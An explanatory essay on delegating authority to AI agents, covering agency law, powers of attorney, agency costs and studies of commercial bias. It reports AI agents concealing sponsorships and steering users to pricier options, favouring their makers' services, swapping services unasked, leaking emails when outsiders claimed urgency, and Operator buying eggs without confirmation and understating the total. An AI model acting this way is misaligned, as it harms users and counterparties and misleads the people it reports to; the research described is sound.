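# Harms from delegating authority to AI agents that act for a user

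## What it means to let an AI agent act in your name

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal its user has set. People use agents to buy and sell things, write messages, negotiate prices and manage accounts. Delegation means giving an agent the power to act for its user, including discretion over how to do it. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent acts without a person first reading its output and deciding whether to act on it. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that this human review limits the harm a chatbot can do.

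Personal agents had reached a mass market by late 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, in September for its more expensive subscriptions. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, and they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). Zuckerberg's figure probably overstates how many people had delegated anything that matters, because people can set up an account without letting the agent spend money.

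### Four positions

In an invented example, a woman who restores furniture at home and sells it asks her AI agent to book a van for each delivery. She is the principal, the person in whose name and for whose benefit the agent acts. The van firm is the counterparty, the business the agent deals with on her behalf. Her neighbour, who shares the drive, is an outsider. If the agent books a van for seven in the morning and it blocks his car in, he is inconvenienced by an arrangement he had no part in.

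Who the principal is depends on who put the agent to work, and this is easy to get wrong. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a machine-learning conference, gives the example of a traveller who tells an airline's AI agent to find a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The agent is helping the traveller, but it is the airline's agent, and the traveller is at best the counterparty. The furniture seller would be in the same position if she rang the van firm and the firm's own agent answered.

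### What the agent may do, and what others may believe

The common law, which judges have built up case by case, has long had rules for people who act on behalf of others, known as the law of agency. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its definition, an agency relationship requires the principal to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent to agree to do so.

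Actual authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do. Some of it is express, and the rest is implied, because no principal can spell out every step. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant whose employer wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for at most $100. UPS charges $95 and the postal service $75. The employer never named a carrier, so an assistant who picks UPS because the postal service has been unreliable has probably stayed within authority. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded it and may have to pay the extra $50. The test they give for doubtful cases is whether the agent believed, and a reasonable person in the agent's place could have believed, that the principal's permission covered the act.

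Apparent authority is the authority that others may reasonably believe an agent has, based on the principal's conduct. Some lawyers call it ostensible authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives two requirements: the principal's words or conduct must have represented to the third party that the agent had authority, and the third party must have reasonably relied on that representation.

An agent can have one kind of authority without the other. Suppose the furniture seller employs a human assistant who has booked vans from the same firm for a year, at prices up to $250, and the seller has paid every bill. She then privately tells the assistant to spend no more than $150, but the assistant forgets and books a van for $220. The assistant had no actual authority to make that booking. But the firm had a year of paid bills to rely on and didn't know about the new limit, so it could probably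 hold the seller to the price. She would then have a claim against the assistant for the $70 above the limit.

Desai and Riedl argue that if principals could disown any deal their agents had made, they would keep the profitable contracts and drop the bad ones, and soon nobody would deal with an agent. That would be worse than holding the seller to the deal, though doing so may seem harsh. The rules on disclosure have a similar purpose. A counterparty who does not know that a principal exists can only judge whether the agent can pay, so the law makes the agent a party to the contract. That gives human agents a strong reason to say whom they work for.

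### Whether software can be an agent in law

All of these rules assume an agent who can consent, owe money and fear a lawsuit. A comment in the Restatement says that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Deborah DeMott, the law professor who effectively drafted the Restatement as its sole Reporter, returned to the question in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) quotes her as describing such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". It is not the common-law agent of either. In Mik's reading, the system's ability to operate independently is legally irrelevant. Adrian McCullagh reaches the same conclusion for Britain, Australia and the United States in an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026). On this view, the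 term "AI agent" describes what the software does and gives it no legal status.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply agency law to AI agents. Kolt says the apparent consensus is that AI systems are not agents in law, and does not claim that they are. The article uses agency law to identify where problems will arise: what information the agent has that the user lacks, how far its authority extends, whose interests it serves, and what happens when it delegates work to other agents. Kolt and DeMott therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, though they do seem to differ on whether autonomy changes anything. Kolt calls AI agents actors rather than mere tools, and notes that the Restatement limits its own position with the words "at present". Kolt also cites scholars who go further, such as Matthew Scherer, who argues that agency law already expects agents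 to have discretion and sometimes to use it against their instructions.

Whether the law treats an AI as an agent or a tool matters because somebody has to pay when it exceeds its instructions. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's point that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If an AI agent booked the seller's $220 van from a firm that had never dealt with her, and the law treated the software as her agent, she might say that it had no authority. The firm would then be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing. If the software were a tool, the booking would look like her own act, and her private limit would be a weak excuse. DeMott's view that the software is a tool therefore seems safer for counterparties.

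An AI agent treated as a tool owes the user none of the loyalty, care and honest reporting that a human agent owes a principal. Desai and Riedl propose treating agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and having engineers build those goals into the software. They argue that software is in some respects easier to hold to its limits than a person. A human assistant can ignore a spending limit and hope not to get caught, but a payment interface can refuse a transaction that exceeds the limit.

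Limits on an agent's authority work well when a machine can check them, as with a price, but less well for a duty like confidentiality. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, cite tests in which AI agents gave away 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. They say such failures happen because an agent cannot reliably verify who its user is and takes in instructions and other people's text through the same channel. They add that the company that trained the model, the company that runs it and the developer who built the product also shape what the agent does. The user cannot see most of what those companies have told it to do.

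Cheong and colleagues are also concerned that users assume an agent is on their side, will keep their secrets and will tell them truthfully what it has done. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that the comparison with human agents "invites misplaced reliance", since consumers may think the software owes them duties that nobody owes them. Providers' terms of service often cap liability and send disputes to arbitration, so even the company behind the agent may owe its customers less than they expect.

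Several authors want to create the missing duties. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* argues that the law should treat developers and deployers of agents as fiduciaries, who must put someone else's interests first. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, proposes adapting agency law to cover developers, who keep hidden influence over agents that work for someone else. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose giving legal effect to what an AI system does and holding people responsible for it, without making the system a legal person.

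The fiduciary approach warrants some caution. Legal scholars proposed much the same for digital platforms over a decade ago, but according to Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, the idea shaped academic debate and never took hold in law. Senator Mark Warner introduced a more modest bill in 2026, described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. It would require consumer agents to work under documented permission that is limited in scope and can be withdrawn by the user, and to keep records of their actions. If someone reads them, those records would help a user find out what went wrong.

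### What delegation costs

Every way of monitoring an agent takes time, including reading its records. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, which is the loss that arises when an agent knows or does things the principal cannot see and does not act exactly as the principal would wish.

Kolt distinguishes two problems for a principal: hidden information before delegating and hidden action afterwards. An employer knows less about a job candidate's competence than the candidate does, and a user likewise can't easily tell whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised task. After delegating, the employer sees some results but not how the employee spent the day, and the user sees a confirmation email but not which options the agent passed over, or why.

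Self-interest is the usual source of trouble with human agents, but Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence of it in AI agents. An agent without self-interest can still serve its principal badly, because instructions always leave things out. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system given an incomplete objective will often push whatever its user forgot to mention to an extreme. For example, the furniture seller asks for the cheapest van, and the agent books one that comes at seven in the morning because she never mentioned the neighbour.

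Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the classic paper on the subject, split the cost of such a relationship into three parts:

*agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss*

Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, such as through audits, budgets and rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to reassure the principal, such as a deposit it forfeits if it misbehaves. The residual loss is the harm that remains after both because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would have served the principal best. For a user with an AI agent, monitoring means setting spending limits, reading logs and answering approval prompts (the agent's requests for permission before it acts). An AI agent has no money to forfeit, so any bonding has to come from the company behind it, perhaps as a promise to refund the user for the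 agent's mistakes.

The numbers in this example are invented. Booking a van by hand takes the seller half an hour, and she values her time at $20 an hour, so the agent saves her $10 per booking. Once in 200 bookings, the agent makes a bad mistake, such as booking a non-refundable lorry for the wrong week, which costs her $600. That averages $3 per booking, so she comes out $7 ahead on each one. Nobody offers her a refund, so the bonding cost is zero.

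She could also check the agent's work. Suppose six minutes of checking per booking cuts the chance of a mistake to one in 1,000, and twelve minutes removes it altogether.

| Checking per booking | Cost of her time | Expected loss from mistakes | Her net gain | Net gain after the neighbour's $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3.00 | $7.00 | −$2.00 |
| 6 minutes | $2.00 | $0.60 | $7.40 | −$1.60 |
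| 12 minutes | $4.00 | $0 | $6.00 | −$3.00 |

The middle row is best for her, and it still leaves one mistake in every thousand bookings. Eliminating mistakes would cost her more than it saves. So an occasional mistake by an agent, or a user not checking everything, does not by itself show that anyone was careless.

This calculation assumes she knows the error rate, which she probably doesn't. If she makes 100 bookings in a year without checking them, there is about a 61% chance that she sees no serious mistake (0.995 to the power of 100). She would learn very little about a one-in-200 risk from a year of good service, and she might well stop checking because of it.

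The last column includes the neighbour's loss, which she leaves out. If one van in twenty blocks him in and makes him miss a shift worth $180, he loses an average of $9 per booking. Her checking doesn't prevent this, because she checks the price and the date. With his loss included, every row is negative, so the arrangement causes a net loss even though she has good reason to continue it. Telling the agent to book nothing before nine o'clock might solve the problem and add $3 to the price. Her own gain would then fall from $7.40 to $4.40, so by her figures the instruction would waste money.

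If the neighbour instead lost an average of $5 per booking, the total in the middle row would be positive and delegation would be worth having overall, but nobody would compensate him for his losses.

### Whose interests an assistant should serve

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), a long report from Google DeepMind, addresses the general question behind the neighbour's case. A chapter by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling deals with value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the right values or instructions. They argue that this problem involves four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society), though people often treat it as a matter between one user and one machine.

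An assistant can go wrong by favouring one party too much at another's expense. It might manipulate the user towards its own goals, or harm society by spreading misinformation in pursuit of them. It might let the user dominate other people. It might serve the developer by keeping users dependent or exposing the public to undue risk. It might also restrict its user too far for some collective purpose, such as national security. Gabriel and Keeling add failures that help nobody, such as when the technology breaks and hurts the user, or has destructive effects on society. They do not count every conflict as a moral failure. For example, an assistant with strong privacy protections may deprive its developer of valuable data, which is a commercial problem rather than an ethical one.

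Gabriel and Keeling conclude that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users, but it is hard to say how loyal that is. Their framework condemns favouring a party *disproportionately*, and they judge proportion by principles that a society would reach through fair deliberation. Kolt similarly wants agents to be loyal to a wider set of social interests as well as to their users. Desai and Riedl object that, without a ranking of whose preferences count, balancing everybody's interests can end in paralysis. That is a fair objection to an assistant that weighs the interests of all of society before booking a van. It has less force against fixed limits. A rule against blocking people in, for example, needs no ranking of preferences. Gabriel and Keeling themselves suggest that rights may settle some conflicts better than weighing interests does.

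"Society" is too broad a category for someone deciding whether to delegate, because it includes both the van firm, which agreed to a deal, and the neighbour, who agreed to nothing. If we separate the two and classify harms by who is harmed, we get four kinds.

Errors at the principal's cost are the simplest: the wrong lorry, the $600. The user pays and usually nobody gains.

A user can also lose awareness and control, even if she loses no money. She may not know what the agent has done in her name, or she may know but be unable to stop or undo it. A sale she hears about only afterwards would count as this kind of harm even at a good price. Gabriel and Keeling worry about users who end up "out of the loop" while their assistants look after them. Hidden actions also make it harder to detect divided loyalty, where an agent serves someone else's interest, such as its maker's, at the user's expense.

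Misrepresentation by an agent harms the counterparty, whether the agent makes false or misleading statements or misleads by leaving something out. For example, an agent might get a lower quote for moving a wardrobe by not mentioning that it is going to a fourth floor without a lift, which saves the user money at the moving firm's expense. Counterparties can also lose out without any deception if the user's agent is the better negotiator.

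Harm to outsiders falls on people like the neighbour. It includes harm too small to notice in a single booking that adds up when many people's agents do the same thing. The seller can switch her agent off and the van firm can turn down a booking, but the neighbour has no such choice, and he may never learn that an agent picked the time.

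## Powers of attorney: how human agents have abused delegated authority

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act in their name, usually over money and property. Once the principal has signed it, the agent can draw on the principal's bank accounts, sell their house, file their tax returns or cash in their investments. The agent need not be a lawyer and is often a spouse, child or other relative. People delegated their affairs this way long before they gave software access to their bank accounts, so there is a long record of what goes wrong.

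Under the traditional common-law rule, the agent's authority ended when the principal lost the mental capacity to make decisions, which is when many families need it most. A durable power of attorney stays in force after that point. Virginia became the first American state to allow one, in 1954, and every state had followed by the mid-1980s. The alternative is for a court to appoint and supervise a guardian, which is slow, expensive and public. People choose a durable power largely to avoid the court, but this also means giving up the court's supervision.

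A general power of attorney is easy to abuse because it covers almost any transaction and nobody routinely checks what the agent does with it. Many states penalise banks that refuse to honour one without cause. A bank also can't easily tell whether a son who withdraws $2,000 a month from his mother's account is paying her carer or spending the money on himself. If the mother has dementia, she may not be able to tell either.

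### How often it happens

Nobody knows how often people who hold a power of attorney steal from the principal. The best figures also include culprits who don't hold one, and they leave out many of the people most likely to be victims.

Ron Acierno and colleagues interviewed 5,777 Americans aged 60 and over by telephone for a survey published in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2010. Of these, 5.2% reported financial abuse by a relative in the past year. The survey left out people with advanced dementia because participants had to be able to follow the questions. *Under the Radar*, a 2011 study of New York State, had the same gap but gave some idea of how much abuse goes unreported. It combined interviews with more than 4,000 older residents with a separate survey of agencies' case records. Residents reported financial exploitation at a rate of about 42 per 1,000 in a year, while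 the agencies had records of about one per 1,000.

In 2019, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied the reports that banks and other financial firms file about suspicious transactions involving older people. The average loss was about $50,000 when the older person knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. The Bureau estimated that the reports filed in 2017 covered less than 2% of actual cases. They probably cover an even smaller share of cases involving powers of attorney, because a valid document makes a withdrawal look normal.

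Denzil Lush, for many years the senior judge of the Court of Protection in England, estimated that financial abuse occurred in 10% to 15% of registered powers of attorney of the kind then in use. He based this on his impression as a judge rather than on a survey, and judges mostly see families that have fallen out.

### The Ferrara case

George Ferrara, a retired stockbroker, made a will in 1999 that left his estate to the Salvation Army. In January 2000, in poor health, he signed a power of attorney that named his nephew Dominick as an agent and allowed gifts of any size to Dominick. By the time George died about three weeks later, Dominick had transferred some $820,000 of his uncle's assets to himself.

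The Salvation Army sued. Dominick argued that his uncle had wanted him to have the money, and the power of attorney did permit the gifts. The lower courts dismissed the claim, but New York's highest court sided with the charity in *Matter of Ferrara* (2006). It held that an agent with unlimited power to make gifts must still make them in the principal's best interest. The gifts failed that test because they stripped the uncle of nearly everything he owned, against the wishes in the uncle's recent will.

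Lawyers call this self-dealing, meaning that an agent uses the principal's authority to benefit himself. The wording of Dominick's authority allowed his actions, so a limit on authority alone would not have covered them. The charity won because he also owed his uncle a duty of loyalty.

### The safeguards in the Uniform Power of Attorney Act

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, completed the Uniform Power of Attorney Act in the same year. More than half of the states have since enacted it, though New York has kept its own statute.

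Under the Act, every agent must act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and do what the principal would reasonably expect or, if the agent doesn't know that, what is in the principal's best interest. The document can't change these duties, but it can modify the duties to be loyal, use ordinary care and avoid conflicts of interest. An agent can sometimes benefit from acting for the principal. For example, a daughter acting as her mother's agent may pay for a new roof on the house she will inherit if her mother needs the roof.

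The principal must expressly grant each power that the Act treats as dangerous, because a general grant of authority does not include them. These powers include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who inherits an account or an insurance policy, and passing the agent's authority on to someone else. Even an agent with express power to make gifts can normally give each recipient no more than the annual federal gift-tax exemption, $19,000 in 2026. An agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant needs further permission to give the principal's property to himself. George Ferrara's nephew would have needed that permission, but Ferrara's document gave it, so these rules would probably not have protected Ferrara.

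The agent must also keep a record of receipts, payments and transactions, unless the power of attorney waives this requirement. The agent doesn't have to show the record to anyone unless a court orders it or the principal, a guardian or a protective agency asks for it. After the principal's death, the executor can also ask for it.

Court review lets other people act for a principal who can't object. The spouse, parents, descendants, likely heirs, carers and anyone else with a sufficient interest in the principal's welfare can ask a judge to examine the agent's conduct. An agent who has broken the rules must restore the property to the value it would have had without the violation. A principal who still has capacity can have the case dismissed. This protects people from meddling relatives, but it also helps an agent who has frightened the principal into silence.

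The last safeguard mainly protects banks. A bank that accepts an apparently valid document in good faith can rely on it even if the document later turns out to be void. The bank can ask the agent to certify the facts under penalty of perjury, but if the bank refuses the document without a good reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the other side's legal costs. The bank may refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent is abusing the principal and reports this to the authorities. Without these rules, honest families would struggle to pay for care, but the rules also make theft easier.

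England and Wales do more of their checking before an agent's authority begins. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a lasting power of attorney has no effect until the Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, has registered it. An independent person must first certify that the principal understands the document and is not under pressure to sign. The agency keeps a public register, investigates complaints and can ask the Court of Protection to remove an agent. Agents can make only modest gifts on customary occasions, such as birthdays, unless the court approves more. But the agency does not routinely inspect agents' accounts, so registration does little to stop an agent who turns dishonest later. Denzil Lush, a retired senior judge of the Court of Protection, said in 2017 that he would never sign a lasting power himself.

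### An agent that does not want the money

Dominick Ferrara wanted his uncle's money. An AI agent has no bank account, but the company that makes or runs it may profit from its choices, and so may a seller who pays that company. Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the lower price.

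In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) expect commercial pressure on AI agents to grow. Advertisers pay for much of the web because people look at it. If agents browse instead, advertisers may spend that money on influencing the agents. Stanford HAI points to Amazon's shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's purchase history to recommend products. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. This shows a conflict of interest, but not that the agent has steered anyone in Amazon's favour.

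### What models do when the operator has a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, included a request to favour certain airlines but left the decision to the model. When the user asked for a flight, the model could choose between two, one of which was sponsored and cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested they were well off, and 49% of the time to poorer users.

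In a second test, the user asked to book an unsponsored flight. The models invented no facts about that flight or the sponsored alternative, but when they mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which performed best of those four models in the first test, failed to disclose it in 98% of such cases.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time when one AI judge marked the replies, but 65% or 71% when other AI judges marked the same replies. The judges disagreed even more about concealment, so the 65% average from Wu and colleagues is best read as a rough figure.

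Maier and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both tested assistants sponsored by payday lenders in conversations with a user in financial distress. Maier and colleagues found that the two OpenAI models promoted the loans in all 200 trials. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them, while every other model did so at least 60% of the time. The models were instructed to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

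In all these tests the operator had asked for favouritism, so the models were partly following instructions. The experiments show how easily a company could turn an assistant against its users, but they are little evidence of how many companies do. Developers have since released newer models, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested one of them, GPT-6 Sol, in a small simulation with 40 test cases. The model only asked a simulated shopper one question. A separate recommender, which was not told who the sponsor was, then chose between two products. A mild mention of the platform's commercial interest changed no choices. When Li told the model outright to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's, sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%.

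### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so random choice would produce a sponsored pick about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table measures how accurately participants identified the promoted books. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

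| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

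The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, which is a problem for any policy that relies on disclosure. The harm from the persuasion is harder to judge. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, and people exposed to the persuasion were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. A seller who pays for promotion may have a worse or more expensive product to sell. These shoppers also made the final choice themselves, unlike someone who delegates the purchase.

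### Favouring the maker without a sponsor

A model may also favour its maker's products without being asked. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation, for which several companies offered comparable products. Ten of the models came from companies with ties to one of those products. To account for a product's general popularity, the team measured how much more often each of these ten chose the affiliated product than the three unaffiliated models did.

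Six of the ten models showed a significant preference when they wrote code in a single reply, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The preference grew when models worked as agents and built a ten-file project. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google services 39.2 points more often than the unaffiliated models did. Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini used Google in the first file, Google services accounted for 90.3% of its choices in later files whose tasks did not require them. Catal and colleagues do not claim that any company intended this, and they did not measure whether it left users worse off. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported that models sometimes replace a service already in a user's code with another provider's, without being asked. Such replacements are closer to exceeding authority than to using discretion badly.

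In one experiment, the cause of an agent's preference for its maker's service can be seen in the agent's instructions. *The Quiet Bundling*, a post on the Free Systems newsletter, describes how researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write code that calls on an AI model. Inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it chose Anthropic's own service more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% without the tool. When the researchers described OpenAI's service as better, it still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time with the tool and 16% without it. Claude Code ships with extra instructions, including a description of when to use Anthropic's service, and the model cited that description in its reasoning. OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI almost every time by default but mostly switched when told that the rival was better.

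Some of the preference may come from the models themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o and a Gemini model which company's model they were, sometimes falsely. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave higher marks to the job candidate or software that matched the identity they had been given. But *The Quiet Bundling* found no such favouritism when models graded code labelled as their own company's work. The preference seems to depend a good deal on the task.

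Paid influence also reaches agents through the tools they use. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, surveyed servers that supply agents with search results, prices and other data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Of 101,363 open servers, 0.57% showed evidence of advertising. The true share of servers with ads may be higher, because the team could not inspect nearly 160,000 others that require a login. Only 9.3% of the ads they found carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many of the ads were affiliate links, which earn the server's operator a commission but may be attached to results the agent would have received anyway.

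### Which safeguards carry over

Express grants of authority carry over best to AI agents because they limit what the agent can do, for example through a spending limit built into the payment software, and don't rely on the agent fearing consequences. A user can also withhold discretion. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request that asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations from the open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The table may have mattered less than the paper's title suggests, since telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4% without it. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser, which left its discretion intact, lowered the rate only to 20.1%. Precise instructions work well for flights, where the choice depends mostly on price, but a user who can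 specify everything has less need for an agent.

Software can keep records more easily than a nephew can, since it can log every step. But in both cases, a record of what the agent bought does not show the $425 offer it passed over. In a subtler example from Li's simulation, an assistant helps a shopper choose between two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. One pair is more comfortable, and the other is better in some different respect. The assistant asks whether comfort matters more than battery life. A shopper who cares mainly about comfort says yes, but so does one who cares most about the quality the assistant never mentioned. The transcripts are identical, but the recommendation is right for only one of the shoppers. When Li had an AI judge review 20 of the slanted conversations, it found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although it also noted that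 the questions had left out an important trade-off. A useful log would have to include the options and questions the agent left out.

The rules that protect banks need new technical mechanisms to work for AI agents. A human agent presents a document that names the principal and sets out the agent's powers. An AI agent usually logs in with the user's own credentials, so the bank cannot tell the agent from the user and cannot refuse a request that exceeds what the user allowed. Stanford HAI proposes verifiable credentials that state who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. These credentials would expire quickly and cover a single task, unlike a durable power of attorney, which can be broad and long-lasting.

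The duty of loyalty that decided the Ferrara case, the perjury penalty for a false certificate and the order to repay all require someone who can be bound by them. Unlike a nephew, software also has no family to face. In a brief, Stanford HAI proposes a fiduciary duty for developers and deployers. They would have to disclose referral fees and similar arrangements, not steer users towards their own products against the users' interests, use the data only for the task unless the user agrees otherwise, and get consent before high-stakes actions. According to the brief, Congress would have to create this duty because courts are unlikely to do so on their own. Agency law requires the principal to control the agent, and users don't control these companies.

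A company has assets and a reputation, which makes it a better defendant than many relatives, but finding a plaintiff is difficult. The Salvation Army had a will in its favour and $820,000 to recover, while a shopper who overpays by $25 has little reason to sue even if she finds out. A million such purchases would cost users $25 million without giving any one of them a case worth bringing. Stanford HAI accepts that this makes private lawsuits insufficient, and wants companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Reporting would help with a deleted inbox or a large unauthorised payment, but less with small overpayments, which the company may have little wish to look for and no single user is likely to report.

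## An unwanted grocery order and a deleted database: errors the principal pays for

An agent can cost its user money even when nobody gains from the mistake. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing Operator, one of the first AI agents that OpenAI offered to the public. It used its own web browser and came with a $200-a-month subscription. Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, but it bought a dozen for $31.43, and he found out from a phone alert.

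### The $31 eggs

Fowler's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) reconstructs most of what happened. Fowler told Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver, and gave it his address. Operator needed to log in to grocery delivery services to search them, so he let it into his accounts. He didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved there, which Operator could now use too.

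Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Four cartons would have met the minimum, at $23.96 before fees. Operator switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a notification of a purchase from his card app. Operator had declined an Instacart membership but spent $13.19 on the eggs, plus a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag.

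It then reported the purchase in its own window with a total of $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. In another test, Operator missed a minus sign on a page and told him that he could switch to an internet plan costing $13 a month. The plan actually cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying.

As a safeguard, OpenAI designed Operator to ask the user to confirm any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but it never asked Fowler. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests OpenAI knew of other cases, though it gave no figures. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

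A request for approval would have helped Fowler, who only wanted to compare prices, but it might not have helped someone who did want eggs. If Operator had asked that person to approve a $19.68 order, they might have agreed and then paid $31.43.

It is somewhat unclear what Fowler had permitted, because he had asked about delivery, given an address and let Operator fill a shopping basket. Desai and Riedl's test is whether a reasonable person in the agent's place could have believed that the permission covered the act. A human assistant who had just seen eggs for $5.99 would probably not have bought some for $13.19 without asking, so Operator seems to have had no actual authority to buy them.

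### Whether the user owes the shop

The main American statute on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, two of these programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The drafters' comments treat the program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

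On that view, Fowler probably owed Instacart for the eggs. But the Act fits his case awkwardly, because he hadn't chosen the purchase. A typical electronic agent in 1999 might reorder stock when supplies ran low, so its owner had in effect chosen each purchase in advance. The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It doesn't define when an action is attributable, so the answer depends on state law.

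Section 10 of the 1999 Act protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. The shopper must promptly tell the business, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from the goods. Fowler's situation was different because his own agent made the mistake. Instacart's checkout screen may well also have counted as a chance to correct it.

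The user could rely only on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely releases one party from a contract when the other had no reason to notice anything wrong. An order for a dozen eggs looks normal to a grocery service. Businesses can't easily avoid responsibility for their software either. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice.

### Whether the bank has to refund the money

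Even if Fowler owed the shop, his bank might have had to cover the loss. Federal rules protect people against unauthorised payments, but the rules for credit cards differ from those for debit cards and bank transfers.

Regulation Z covers credit cards. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. If someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. Fowler could fairly argue that Operator had no authority to spend his money. It would be harder for him to argue that he received no benefit, because the eggs were delivered to him.

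A user who has delegated shopping in general has a weaker case than Fowler, who never authorised any purchase. Under an official comment on the regulation, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or co-worker to make purchases is liable even when that person exceeds their authority. The liability lasts until the cardholder tells the card company that the person may no longer use the card. If the comment applies to software, a user who let an agent spend up to $15 on groceries would owe the full $31.43.

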